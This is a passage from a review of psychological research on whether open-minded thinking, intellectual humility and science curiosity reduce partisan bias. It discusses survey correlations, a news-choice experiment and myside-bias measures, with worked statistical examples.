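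Kahan and Corbin's strict question made a floor effect more likely, because many of the conservative Republicans who told Pew that human activity contributes to warming at least to some degree would presumably not have called it the main cause. But a floor effect could only flatten a rise among conservatives, not turn it into a fall, so the slight decline in Kahan and Corbin's data, if real, needs another explanation.

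Baron also suggested that AOT may mainly affect which side people identify with. In the same data, AOT correlated substantially with liberalism, while the Cognitive Reflection Test did not correlate with politics. If open-minded people tend to become liberals, comparing people within each party will miss much of the trait's effect. For example, some conservatives who came to accept climate change may have stopped calling themselves conservative, and the open-minded people who still do would disproportionately be those the evidence had not persuaded.

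### Later surveys of belief by party

In a 2018 study, Neil Stenhouse and colleagues found no significant interaction between AOT and political ideology. This counts against a large effect, but interactions are hard to detect. In a survey with 200 people from each party, the correlation between AOT and a belief would have to differ between the parties by about 0.20 for the difference to be statistically significant, so a survey of that size could easily miss a modest widening of the gap between the parties.

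The third study in Pennycook and colleagues' 2020 paper had a somewhat larger sample of 778 Americans, including 302 Democrats, 239 independents and 223 Republicans. It used only the "opinions" version of their AOT scale, which reduces the religious bias in the older wording. The table shows how AOT scores correlated with some of the views they asked about.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
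|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are at least partly causing global warming, and it is serious | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Evolution is the best explanation of our origins | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Stem cell research is productive | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Vaccines do not cause autism | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Nuclear power is safe and viable | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| The death penalty should be available | −0.28 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

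On global warming, the interaction with party was significant, as Kahan and Corbin had also found. But the correlation among Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.09. With 223 Republicans, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.04 to 0.22. Open-mindedness may therefore make no difference among Republicans, or make them somewhat more accepting, but it is unlikely to make them much more sceptical.

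These results also limit how much a floor effect can explain. Pennycook and colleagues used a seven-point scale and a question that was easier to agree with, and the average answer was 74 out of 100. Few groups of Republicans could have been near the bottom of that scale, but the gap still widened.

If people reason to protect their political identity, according to Pennycook and colleagues, AOT should push the two parties in opposite directions. It did not do so significantly on any scientific issue they studied. Among ten political opinions, it did so only on the death penalty, although higher AOT was also associated with less economic conservatism among Democrats and slightly more among Republicans. On stem cells and vaccines, open-minded people in both parties were more likely to agree with scientists. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that reasoning is, on balance, helpful.

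That conclusion is probably too strong. A correlation near zero among Republicans could conceal two tendencies that cancel out, one toward the evidence and one toward the party's position. The results on nuclear power also fit poorly with the theory that open-mindedness leads people to scientific views. Pennycook and colleagues counted support for nuclear power as the pro-science answer, but Democrats with higher AOT scores supported it less, which brought them closer to the usual liberal position. The survey also can't show whether open-mindedness shapes opinions or opinions shape how people answer the questionnaire.

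It is also unclear why AOT predicts so much less among Republicans. Poor data are an unlikely cause, since Republicans answered about as consistently as Democrats and admitted answering at random about as often. Some Republicans may have resisted the questions because they heard the word "evidence" as a liberal slogan, but the Cognitive Reflection Test, which doesn't use such language, also predicted less among Republicans. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that conservatives' beliefs may depend more on their social groups and sources of information. If so, an open-minded Republican might weigh what they read fairly and still not move toward the scientific consensus, because the sources they trust give them different evidence.

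Kahan and Corbin and Pennycook and colleagues drew different conclusions from fairly similar data. In both surveys, more open-minded Democrats or liberals were more likely to accept climate change, while open-mindedness made little difference among Republicans or conservatives. The wider partisan gap on climate change among more open-minded people therefore seems fairly reliable, even though Stenhouse and colleagues didn't detect it. There is much less support for the claim that open-minded conservatives use their thinking skills to reject climate science.

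### Open-mindedness against ideology

In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak asked whether AOT is more than a marker of liberalism. They chose nine dubious or exaggerated claims that would appeal to liberals, reasoning that if AOT were only a marker of liberalism, high scorers would believe them too. Dolan (2026) reports in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* that the participants were American adults recruited online.

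Liberals were more likely to agree with each of the nine claims. AOT correlated with liberalism at 0.36 in the sample, yet it had no significant positive correlation with agreement with any of them, and five of the correlations were significantly negative.

Their published figures also make it possible to estimate how AOT relates to each claim among people with the same ideology. The formula for this partial correlation is:

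partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

In this formula, r₁ is the correlation between AOT and the claim, r₂ between ideology and the claim, and r₃ between AOT and ideology. The last column of the table gives the result for six of the claims.

| Claim | Share agreeing | Correlation with liberalism | Correlation with AOT | AOT, holding ideology constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
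| The Trump campaign staged the July 2024 assassination attempt | 29% | 0.34 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| Prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students | 34% | 0.24 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| White and Asian Americans rig the economy | 18% | 0.14 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Most living white Americans descend from slave owners | 46% | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Institutions are designed to pay women much less for the same work | 68% | 0.39 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
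| Women face discrimination in getting a degree | 39% | 0.49 | 0.06 | −0.14 |

For all nine claims, the partial correlation is negative, ranging from −0.14 to −0.33. AOT seems unrelated to agreement with the claim about women's pay until ideology is controlled for, because two tendencies offset each other. High scorers are more often liberal, and liberals tend to agree with the claim, but high scorers agree less than other people of the same ideology. Stanovich and Toplak conjecture that AOT scales measure a tendency to set aside one's existing beliefs while considering whether something else might be true.

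This is better evidence for AOT than the climate surveys, because agreeing with these claims is more clearly a mistake. But some of the claims are less clearly false than others. Someone who agrees that universities conspire against minorities may be thinking of the past, as Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge. For the claim about slave owners, they cite answers from AI chatbots, which are a weak basis for scoring respondents' accuracy.

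Some of the result could also come from people who tend to agree with any statement. They would endorse the false claims and score near the middle of the AOT scale, probably below the average. This can't explain all of the result, because AOT had almost no correlation with a scale of anti-establishment attitudes, which should show the same distortion.

Stanovich and Toplak left out claims that appeal to conservatives because people who score high on AOT might reject them simply for being conservative. This is a reasonable way to separate AOT from liberalism, but it means the study doesn't show whether open-minded conservatives resist falsehoods that suit their own side, or whether the gap between liberals and conservatives is smaller among high scorers. The correlations average over everyone in the sample, so some of the resistance may have come from conservatives, who had little reason to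 believe the claims anyway.

### Humility and dislike of opponents

Surveys of intellectual humility have mostly measured affective polarization rather than the opinion gap. In *Intellectual humility and between-party animus*, Bowes, Blanchard and colleagues (2020) gave several intellectual humility questionnaires to two community samples. People who scored higher consistently reported less hostility toward the other party, even after the researchers accounted for related traits such as general humility. The researchers also found some evidence that strong political beliefs were less closely linked to hostility among intellectually humble people.

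Earlier results were less consistent. Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman found almost no relation between humility and how warmly people rated each party. But they adjusted for political identification, demographics and the wish to look good, which Bowes and colleagues suspect may have removed part of humility itself. Averaging across Democrats and Republicans can also hide an effect. If humble Democrats feel warmer toward the Republican Party than other Democrats do, and humble Republicans feel less warm toward it than other Republicans do, the two differences partly cancel out. The interaction between humility and party is more informative, and Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman found a small one, in which party predicted favouritism less strongly among humble people.

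The results also depend on whether a questionnaire measures general humility or humility about a specific topic. Nadelhoffer and colleagues surveyed two online samples of 275 and 318 people and found that general humility had a weak or negligible relation to hostility, while humility about politics, climate change or immigration had a significant negative relation. In earlier research, the two kinds of humility correlated at only 0.24 to 0.63, so a person can be humble in general and dogmatic about immigration.

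*Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Shauna Bowes and Arber Tasimi that added a behavioural measure. They recruited 473 Americans who were either Republicans or Democrats and either Christians or atheists. Participants rated their opponents and also chose how difficult a puzzle to assign to someone from the opposing political or religious group, so those who felt hostile could make the task harder. Humble people showed less hostility on both measures, and the pattern was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

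Humility explained 3% to 5% of the variation in polarization beyond what strength of belief explained. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.17 to −0.22 (based on the square root of that share). Among people with equally strong beliefs, roughly 55% to 57% of the humbler half would be in the less hostile half, compared with 50% if humility and hostility were unrelated. The relation is real but too weak to predict much about any one person.

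### Whether humble people simply care less

Bowes and Tasimi's adjustment for strength of belief is one argument against the idea that humble people are less hostile only because they have weaker political convictions. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds* that Jonah Koetke and Karina Schumann tested this idea more directly by combining nine surveys with 3,248 participants. In eight of the surveys, humility had only a very weak negative relation to how strongly people identified with their ideology. Koetke and Schumann consider this relation too small to matter and think it reached statistical significance only because the sample was so large. In seven of those eight surveys, humble people were also slightly more liberal.

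The ninth survey used a more detailed humility scale and asked people how certain they were that their political views were correct. Humility was not significantly related to that certainty either. Koetke finds these results encouraging because they suggest that even committed partisans can be humble and might therefore be less hostile.

But the ninth survey can also be read less encouragingly. If people who score high on humility are as certain about politics as everyone else, they may not be humble about the subjects where they most need to be. Some of them might have good grounds for their certainty, and one survey is limited evidence, but this result gives no reason to expect humble people to be better calibrated about politics.

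Bowes and Tasimi's results raise a similar doubt. They used the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, and the part most related to evidence, openness to revising one's views, was generally the weakest predictor of low hostility, especially in the puzzle task. Respect for opponents and not taking disagreement personally are good reasons to give someone an easier puzzle, but choosing a puzzle doesn't require evaluating evidence.

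Some research looks more directly at how people handle information. Hodge and colleagues found that people who were humble about their political views identified more possible weaknesses in their own perspective and more possible strengths in the opposing one. Porter and Schumann found, according to a summary by Heterodox Academy, that humbler people exposed themselves to a larger share of opposing political views. Both habits should help a person judge fairly, but someone can read an opponent's argument mainly to find fault with it, so researchers also ask people to rate the arguments.

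## Science curiosity: a survey pattern and a news-choice experiment

In the climate surveys, Democrats and Republicans with high AOT scores were further apart than those with low scores. Kahan and his colleagues had built the Science Curiosity Scale to find out who enjoys science documentaries, but one of their surveys also asked about disputed risks. Unlike with AOT, the parties were no further apart among more curious respondents. On the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, Kahan called the data baffling and said they might not reflect a real effect.

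In 2017 he and Asheley Landrum, Katie Carpenter, Laura Helft and Kathleen Hall Jamieson published *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, which reported survey results and an experiment. They concluded that science curiosity counteracts politically biased thinking. Most of the evidence for treating curiosity as a sign of fair judgment comes from this one paper.

### The survey

Landrum and Kahan (2018), in *Effective Climate Communication*, describe a national online survey of 2,500 people. The researchers measured science curiosity. They also used a test with right answers to measure science comprehension, which is knowledge of scientific facts and methods and the ability to reason with them.

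Participants said whether they agreed that there is solid evidence of human-caused global warming. Agreement rose with comprehension among liberal Democrats and fell with it among conservative Republicans, but it rose with curiosity in both groups. Participants also rated how much risk global warming and fracking pose to human health, safety or prosperity. According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, curious people saw more risk in both, whatever their politics.

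Kahan's first blog report also covered other risks, including gun possession, marijuana legalization and pornography. Curious people tend to know slightly more science, so he estimated the effect of each trait, comprehension and curiosity, while holding the other constant. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans with greater comprehension disagreed more about the risks. Greater curiosity went with more worry in both groups about some risks, less worry in both about others, and no clear difference for still others.

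The result surprised Kahan because he had long argued that it is rational for individuals to share their group's view on an issue such as climate change. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. On this theory, people who reason well are better at defending their group's view, so Democrats and Republicans who reason well disagree more than those who don't. Kahan thinks curious people are an exception because they enjoy discovering that the world isn't as they expected. If that pleasure leads them to read more evidence against their own side, curious Democrats and Republicans should form more similar views.

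Agreement on the direction of change doesn't show that curious people are more accurate, although they were closer to the scientific consensus on climate change. In Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, Kahan wrote that the most curious people also tend to converge on what the evidence shows about private gun ownership and nuclear power. Ratings of concern can't establish this, because there is no agreed correct level of worry about guns or fracking to compare them with.

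### Whether curiosity narrows the gap

Summaries of this research make three different claims: that curiosity doesn't widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans, that it offsets the widening that goes with greater comprehension, and that it narrows the gap. The table shows how these claims differ, using invented figures for the gap in points.

| Claim | Gap among incurious people, from low to high comprehension | Gap among curious people, from low to high comprehension |
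|---|---|---|
| Curiosity doesn't widen the gap | 20, rising to 40 | 20, rising to 40 |
| Curiosity offsets the widening | 20, rising to 40 | 20, staying at 20 |
| Curiosity narrows the gap | 20, rising to 40 | 10, rising to 30 |

The survey supports the first claim. If curious people in both parties are more concerned about global warming by similar amounts, the gap between the parties stays about the same. This is still interesting because Kahan had found wider gaps among people who scored high on almost every other measure of good reasoning.

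Kahan has made the second claim several times. In another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he wrote that curiosity counteracts the association between comprehension and polarization. To show this, researchers would have to find that comprehension widens the partisan gap less among curious people than among incurious ones, which is an interaction between party, comprehension and curiosity. Estimating the effect of curiosity with comprehension held constant doesn't test for that interaction.

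Science curiosity doesn't offset the polarizing effect of science comprehension if it raises acceptance of climate change equally in both parties. Suppose high comprehension raises acceptance by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 10 among Republicans, while high curiosity raises it by 10 in both parties. Republicans high in both traits show no net change, which can look like an offset, but Democrats high in both go up by 20 points, so the gap still grows by 20, as it would with comprehension alone. Kahan reported that highly curious people seemed to resist the usual widening, which would be a real offset, but he gives no estimate of its size in his blog posts.

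The third claim, that more curious people are less polarized, is the most common and has the least support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where several of the researchers worked, wrote in its news release *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases* that polarization becomes "progressively smaller" as curiosity rises. In 2018, Kahan described curious people as less polarized than others with similar politics. For this to be true of climate change, curiosity would have to make more difference among Republicans than among Democrats, and it isn't enough to show that views in both parties shift in the same direction.

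Even a narrower gap might only reflect a ceiling effect. Suppose 80% of incurious Democrats and 30% of incurious Republicans accept climate change, and curiosity doubles the odds of acceptance in both parties. Acceptance would then be 89% among curious Democrats and 46% among curious Republicans. The gap would fall from 50 points to 43 because Democrats had less room to rise. This is the reverse of the floor effect that Baron suspected in the AOT data.

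### The news-choice experiment

The survey couldn't show whether curious people read more evidence against their own side, so Kahan and his colleagues let people choose what to read. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he explained that each participant saw two headlines about climate science, one for a story that supported concern about human-caused climate change and one for a sceptical story. Participants had to pick the story that interested them more, knowing they would answer questions about it afterwards.

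The researchers assigned participants to one of two pairs of headlines. In each pair, one headline presented its evidence as a surprise and the other presented it as more of the same.

| Surprising story | Headline supporting concern | Sceptical headline |
|---|---|---|
| The one supporting concern | "Scientists Report Surprising Evidence: Arctic Ice Melting Even Faster Than Expected" | "Scientists Find Still More Evidence that Global Warming Actually Slowed in Last Decade" |
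| The sceptical one | "Scientists Find Still More Evidence Linking Global Warming to Extreme Weather" | "Scientists Report Surprising Evidence: Ice Increasing in Antarctic" (the headline added that this ice was not raising sea levels) |

Kahan's post swaps the names of the two conditions, but the wording of the headlines leaves little doubt about which story was meant to surprise. Reason's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking About Climate Change* also classifies the "slowed" headline as unsurprising and the Arctic one as surprising.

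People low in curiosity tended to choose the story that suited their politics. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to choose the story that went against their politics, with a margin of error of 19 points. Kahan's figure seems to apply to cases where the opposing story was also the surprising one, since those are the choices he describes.

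PBS reported that conservative Republicans with above-average curiosity had a 62% chance of choosing the story that supported climate concern, while moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44% chance of choosing the sceptical story. Kahan wrote that curious people on both sides preferred the surprising story from the other side, but a 44% chance means most of these Democrats would still have chosen the story that suited them.

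Given the margin of error, the true difference is somewhere between 13 and 51 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the effect could be modest or very large. The estimate is about as precise as one from comparing two groups of about 50 people each. Landrum and Kahan report a sample of 3,000 for the experiment, but a graph of the story choices in Scientific American gives 750, so perhaps only a quarter of the participants made this choice.

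### What a choice of headline can show

The experiment compared stories with people's politics rather than their beliefs. In the studies by Bago and colleagues, most participants in both parties accepted human-caused climate change. In Kahan's own survey, curious Republicans accepted it more often than other Republicans did. Some of the curious Republicans who chose the story about Arctic ice may therefore have already agreed with it. Curious Democrats are especially likely to accept climate change, so the sceptical Antarctic story would have challenged them more, and fewer of them chose it. The difference between 62% and 44% fits this explanation, although the Antarctic story may also have sounded less interesting.

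Wanting to be surprised is also different from wanting to see opposing evidence. Suppose incurious people choose the story that suits their politics 70% of the time, whether or not it is surprising, and curious people choose the surprising story 60% of the time, whichever side it suits. Curious people then choose the opposing story 60% of the time when it is the surprising one and 40% of the time when it isn't. Incurious people choose it 30% of the time in both cases, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 10. Outside an experiment, many people can find plenty of surprising stories that suit their politics, and a curious person could be happy reading only those.

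The researchers assigned the headlines but did not manipulate curiosity, so people who differed in science curiosity may also have differed in other traits. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating the Psychometric Validity of Science Curiosity*, Simila (2026) gave undergraduates questionnaires and found that openness, intellectual humility and other kinds of curiosity were among the traits that together predicted science curiosity. No single trait predicted it independently of the others, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions. But it is plausible that some of the difference in story choice came from humility or openness.

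The experiment measured which stories participants chose to read, and PBS noted that the results don't show whether participants changed their views afterward. A curious Republican might have read about the melting ice, found it fascinating and given it no weight. The experiment is therefore of limited use for choosing debate judges, because they hear both sides whatever they would have chosen to read.

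People who prefer surprising findings can end up reading more false ones. Suppose two studies each report a result that is eight times as likely if the study's claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a claim that was 50% likely beforehand becomes 89% likely. A surprising claim that was only 10% likely becomes 47% likely, so it is still more likely to be false than true. People who prefer surprising findings can still judge them fairly if they remember how unlikely each claim was beforehand, but the experiment didn't test whether curious people do this.

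Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022), in *Inquisitive but not discerning*, found that the answer may depend on the kind of curiosity. They ran four studies with Americans recruited online and distinguished interest curiosity, the enjoyment of exploring new ideas, from deprivation curiosity, the wish to relieve the discomfort of an unanswered question. The two often occur together, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.50 in earlier research.

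Zedelius and colleagues found that people high in interest curiosity knew more and were better at judging the quality of information. People high in deprivation curiosity were more likely to claim familiarity with invented concepts, to find meaning in nonsense sentences and to believe disinformation. A lack of analytic thinking didn't explain these errors. The results are mildly reassuring about science curiosity, because Kahan defines it in terms of pleasure, which makes it sound more like interest curiosity. But the evidence is indirect, because the paper's analyses are about interest and deprivation curiosity. The 543 people in the first study also completed a science curiosity questionnaire, but for a separate purpose.

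### Replications and related studies

The news-choice experiment has no known independent replication, which is a serious weakness because its estimate is so imprecise. Studies with small effective samples often exaggerate the effects they detect, so a replication might well find a difference of less than 32 points.

The survey pattern has somewhat more evidence behind it, but Simila still counts only a handful of studies in which curiosity offsets politically motivated reasoning. The summary of *Reducing the administrative demands of the science curiosity scale*, which tested the shorter versions of the scale, describes curious people as less likely to hold politically polarized views. However, Kahan was one of the researchers, and their main aim was to check that the shorter questionnaires worked.

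A Finnish study, *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (Dawson, Julku and colleagues, 2024), examined judgment in a more everyday setting. It showed adults a real petition about whether peat is a renewable resource, a question with large economic and environmental consequences in Finland. Participants read six online articles of varying scientific quality while deciding how to vote. Curiosity combined with positive attitudes toward science was related to how people engaged with the articles and how well they recognised reliable evidence, and this motivation mattered more than skill with numbers.

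This is encouraging, because recognising reliable evidence is closer to fair judgment than picking a headline is. But Dawson and colleagues grouped curiosity with positive attitudes toward science, so trust in scientists may explain the result as much as curiosity does. They also found that people relied heavily on a source's social standing, such as that of a well-known news outlet, even beyond the quality of its evidence. The study doesn't replicate Kahan's, because its main question wasn't whether people would accept evidence against their own political side.

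A better test of cause would be to raise curiosity in a randomly chosen group and see whether they judge evidence differently. In 2018 Kahan proposed a research programme to raise curiosity in schoolchildren and adults, and to find out which messages arouse curiosity in people who usually have little. Kashdan (2025), in *A curiosity intervention to increase open-mindedness and reduce political polarization*, announced research on an intervention with a similar aim. Even if such an intervention works, it won't show that people who already score high on a curiosity questionnaire judge more fairly.

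### How far science knowledge divides people

The claim that curiosity is special depends on Kahan's belief that other reasoning traits make polarization worse. Other researchers think he overstates this harm. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue that most studies of this question examine the same few issues, such as climate change and evolution. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 issues that a separate group had rated as politically divisive.

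Party and ideology predicted opinions on most of these issues less strongly than one might expect. In the two samples, overall agreement with the positions scored as pro-science correlated at 0.36 and 0.37 with results on a 12-question test of basic science knowledge, but at only −0.14 and −0.15 with conservative ideology. On global warming, however, party predicted belief more strongly than science knowledge did, with correlations of −0.45 and −0.27 for party and 0.05 and 0.15 for knowledge.

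To test whether better reasoning divides the parties, they combined three measures: the Cognitive Reflection Test, an AOT scale and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. Unlike science comprehension, this combined score leaves out knowledge of science, but Kahan's theory makes the same prediction for both. The table shows how the score correlated with the pro-science answer on six of the issues.

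| Issue | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The big bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Vaccine safety | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

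The relation between reasoning and belief differed significantly by party on 12 of the 17 issues, usually because good reasoning went with the pro-science answer in one party and made little difference in the other. The two parties had significant correlations in opposite directions on no issue in the first sample, and only on global warming, evolution and the big bang in the second. Of the 68 correlations across both parties and both samples, 40 were significantly positive and only 6 significantly negative.

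These counts depend on the choice of issues. Views on several of the 17, including homeopathy, acupuncture and "detox" treatments, differed little by party, so there was little political disagreement for good reasoning to widen. Some of the answers scored as pro-science are open to dispute, such as those on the gender wage gap and the accuracy of stereotypes. The quality of the second sample is also doubtful, because nearly half of its members failed an attention check and the researchers kept them in. However, the correlations were similar among those who passed and those who failed.

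The widening that Kahan reported on climate change looks real. In two further experiments, with 808 and 911 people, Pennycook and colleagues asked participants to rate arguments about warming from 0 to 100. Their estimates imply that people who got every question wrong on the Cognitive Reflection Test agreed more with arguments that suited their party than with opposing ones, by about 9 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. Among people who got every question right, the differences were about 35 and 38 points.

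But a political motive may not be the reason. The researchers told half of the participants to view the arguments "through a political lens". If good reasoners use their skill to defend their party, this instruction should have increased the difference between good reasoners of opposing parties. Instead, the difference among people with perfect scores fell to about 24 points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. The instruction clearly changed the relation between reasoning and polarization only in the second experiment. Perhaps people who reason well already saw climate change politically, or resisted the instruction, but the result does not fit Kahan's theory well.

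Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, studied a new scientific issue as it became political, surveying people in March and December 2020. Their measure of reasoning included science knowledge, along with numeracy, cognitive reflection and resistance to nonsense. In all three countries and across party lines, people with higher scores believed fewer falsehoods about the virus and were less hesitant about vaccination. In the United States, there was some evidence of a wider political gap among high scorers in December, but not in March.

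*Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, an analysis of data from 10,641 people in 26 countries, found that people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did, especially in English-speaking countries. The gap was larger among people with more education, but the increase was small and uncertain.

These results make curiosity look less exceptional. On vaccines and genetically modified food, people in both parties who reasoned well were closer to the scientific consensus, a pattern Kahan thought distinguished curiosity from other traits. Curiosity may still differ from other traits on climate change, where the gap between the parties is wider among people who reason well. To find out, researchers would need to measure curiosity, comprehension and prior belief in the same people across many issues, then observe how those people treat evidence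 they are assigned to read.

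## Laboratory tests of how people treat arguments for and against their own side

Since the 1980s, psychologists have had people produce or judge arguments on both sides of an issue and compared how they treat each side. These tests examine how people handle arguments, whereas headline choices show only what they are willing to read. Most of this research concerns AOT and intellectual humility rather than science curiosity. AOT scores have repeatedly failed to predict who favours their own side, although Baron designed AOT largely as a standard for avoiding that bias. Humility scores have predicted it better, but probably only slightly.

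### How researchers score myside bias

The simplest method is to count arguments. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates to write down arguments for and against their own position on three issues, such as whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. The score is the number of arguments for the student's own position minus the number against it, so a student who lists five in favour and two against scores 3. Someone who lists few opposing arguments may still be able to think of more. David Perkins, who developed the task, found that people could develop their arguments much further when an experimenter prompted them.

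Other researchers supply the arguments and ask people to rate them. They choose arguments that experts consider about equally strong on both sides, so that a difference in ratings should come from the person rating them. The bias score is the person's average rating of arguments for their own side minus their average rating of arguments for the other side. For example, a supporter of nuclear power who rates the arguments in favour at 5.2 on average and the arguments against at 3.9, on a scale from 1 to 7, has a bias score of 5.2 − 3.9 = 1.3 points. An opponent with the reverse ratings would also score 1.3.

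This only works if the arguments are equally strong. If the arguments for nuclear power deserve ratings half a point higher, the supporter's true bias is 0.8 and the opponent's is 1.8. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the average is still correct, but the individual scores are wrong, and researchers need accurate individual scores to find out whether a trait predicts bias.

According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, participants in one series of experiments could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. At that ratio, people would rate a bad argument for their own side well above a good argument for the other side.

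Researchers can also describe a single study and vary only its result, as Kahan did with his reasoning test. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski gave people flawed imaginary experiments whose conclusions either fitted their opinions or didn't, and looked at how harshly they criticised the flaws. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 people judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, or about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, about 69% of people shown the version that suits their side judge it more favourably than the average person shown the other version.

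Prior beliefs can justify some of the difference in how people treat arguments for and against their own side, so a bias score above zero doesn't prove irrationality. Researchers who study traits ask the narrower question of whether people with high trait scores have lower bias scores than other people.

### The null results for AOT

In Toplak and Stanovich's experiment, the students listed more arguments for their own side than against it on all three issues. Stanovich and Toplak wrote in a 2023 review that the size of this bias did not correlate with AOT scores, dogmatism or need for cognition. Cognitive ability didn't predict it either. Students further along in their degrees were less biased, perhaps because they had learned to present both sides, or because those who stayed at university differed from those who left.

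In 2007, Macpherson and Stanovich had people complete two tasks, listing arguments and evaluating evidence. They also measured participants' AOT and need for cognition. None of the four correlations between a trait and a bias score was statistically significant.

In the same year, Stanovich and West published two experiments with a total of 1,484 university students. They compared groups whose circumstances gave them a reason to prefer one answer. For example, smokers were less likely than non-smokers to acknowledge the dangers of second-hand smoke, and people who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. Across eight such comparisons, the gap between groups was about the same regardless of people's thinking styles.

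The sample was large, but this design is closer to a survey of differences in opinion than to a test of how people treat arguments, because the researchers did not give participants evidence and observe how they responded to it. Smokers may play down second-hand smoke because they want it to be harmless, or because they know less about it.

In 2019, Eichmeier and Stenhouse had people rate the strength of arguments. Scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated with party, as they usually do, but Stanovich and Toplak report no sign that the scores were related to bias in the ratings. In a 2022 study of political reasoning, Guay and Johnston likewise found that openness and the need for certainty, two traits related to AOT, did not predict how biased people were.

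Stanovich and Toplak's review gives no coefficients for these null results, which makes them harder to interpret. In a study of 112 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between AOT and bias were −0.20, a study of that size would miss it more than 40% of the time. A single null result is therefore weak evidence, but four independent studies of that size would all miss such a correlation only about 4% of the time.

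Bias scores are also noisier than the ratings they come from. When two ratings are equally reliable and have similar spreads, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of difference = (reliability of each rating − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.80 and the two correlate at 0.60 because some people give high marks to everything, the difference between them, which is the measure of bias, has a reliability of only (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. If the true correlation between actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and bias were −0.30, and the AOT scale had a reliability of 0.84, the expected observed correlation would be only about −0.19. Some older studies could have missed a real effect for this reason.

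A more recent study largely avoids the problem. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans to judge whether 80 political headlines were true. Half of the headlines favoured each party, and half of each set were true. The researchers used signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people tell true claims from false ones from how readily they answer "true". They calculated the second of these, the acceptance threshold, separately for headlines that suited a participant's party and headlines that didn't:

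threshold = −½ × (z(share of true headlines accepted) + z(share of false headlines accepted))

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. Suppose Maya accepts 70% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones when they suit her party, which gives a threshold of −0.26. When headlines suit the other party, she accepts 40% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, which gives a threshold of 0.55. Her myside bias is the difference, 0.81, slightly above the sample's average of 0.66. She is about equally good at telling true from false for both kinds of headline, but she needs more convincing to accept those that suit the other party.

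This score had a reliability of 0.75, high enough to detect a moderate effect. Hubeny and colleagues had predicted before the study that people with high AOT scores would be less biased. Instead, they were slightly more biased, with a correlation of 0.13. After the researchers adjusted for party, the correlation fell to 0.05 and was no longer significant. With 274 people, that result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.07 and 0.17, so AOT might be almost unrelated to bias or go with slightly more of it, but is unlikely to go with much less. A second study, about COVID-19 vaccines, found no robust link between myside bias and either AOT or humility.

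Stanovich and Toplak add the indirect argument that conservatives score lower on AOT scales but are no more biased than liberals. This adds little, because if AOT correlated at 0.30 with liberalism and −0.30 with bias, and nothing else connected politics with bias, liberalism would correlate with bias at only −0.09. Researchers could easily miss a correlation that small.

### Why AOT predicts other errors

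Stanovich and Toplak call these results a paradox because AOT predicts most other reasoning errors that psychologists study. In the "Linda problem", for example, people read about a woman who cares deeply about social justice, and many say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People with high AOT scores make fewer errors on problems like this and are less likely to expect a run of luck to reverse. AOT scores also correlate negatively with superstition, at −0.44 in a university sample and −0.59 in an online one.

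Baron and his colleagues describe AOT as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding myside bias. A scale that predicts superstition but not myside bias is therefore an odd measure of AOT, and Stanovich and Toplak write that the findings "constitute an embarrassment" to Baron's view. They acknowledge that the findings also fit poorly with their own view, since they think AOT measures a willingness to set aside one's first response and imagine that something else is true. That willingness should help people evaluate opposing arguments as much as it helps them solve puzzles such as the Linda problem.

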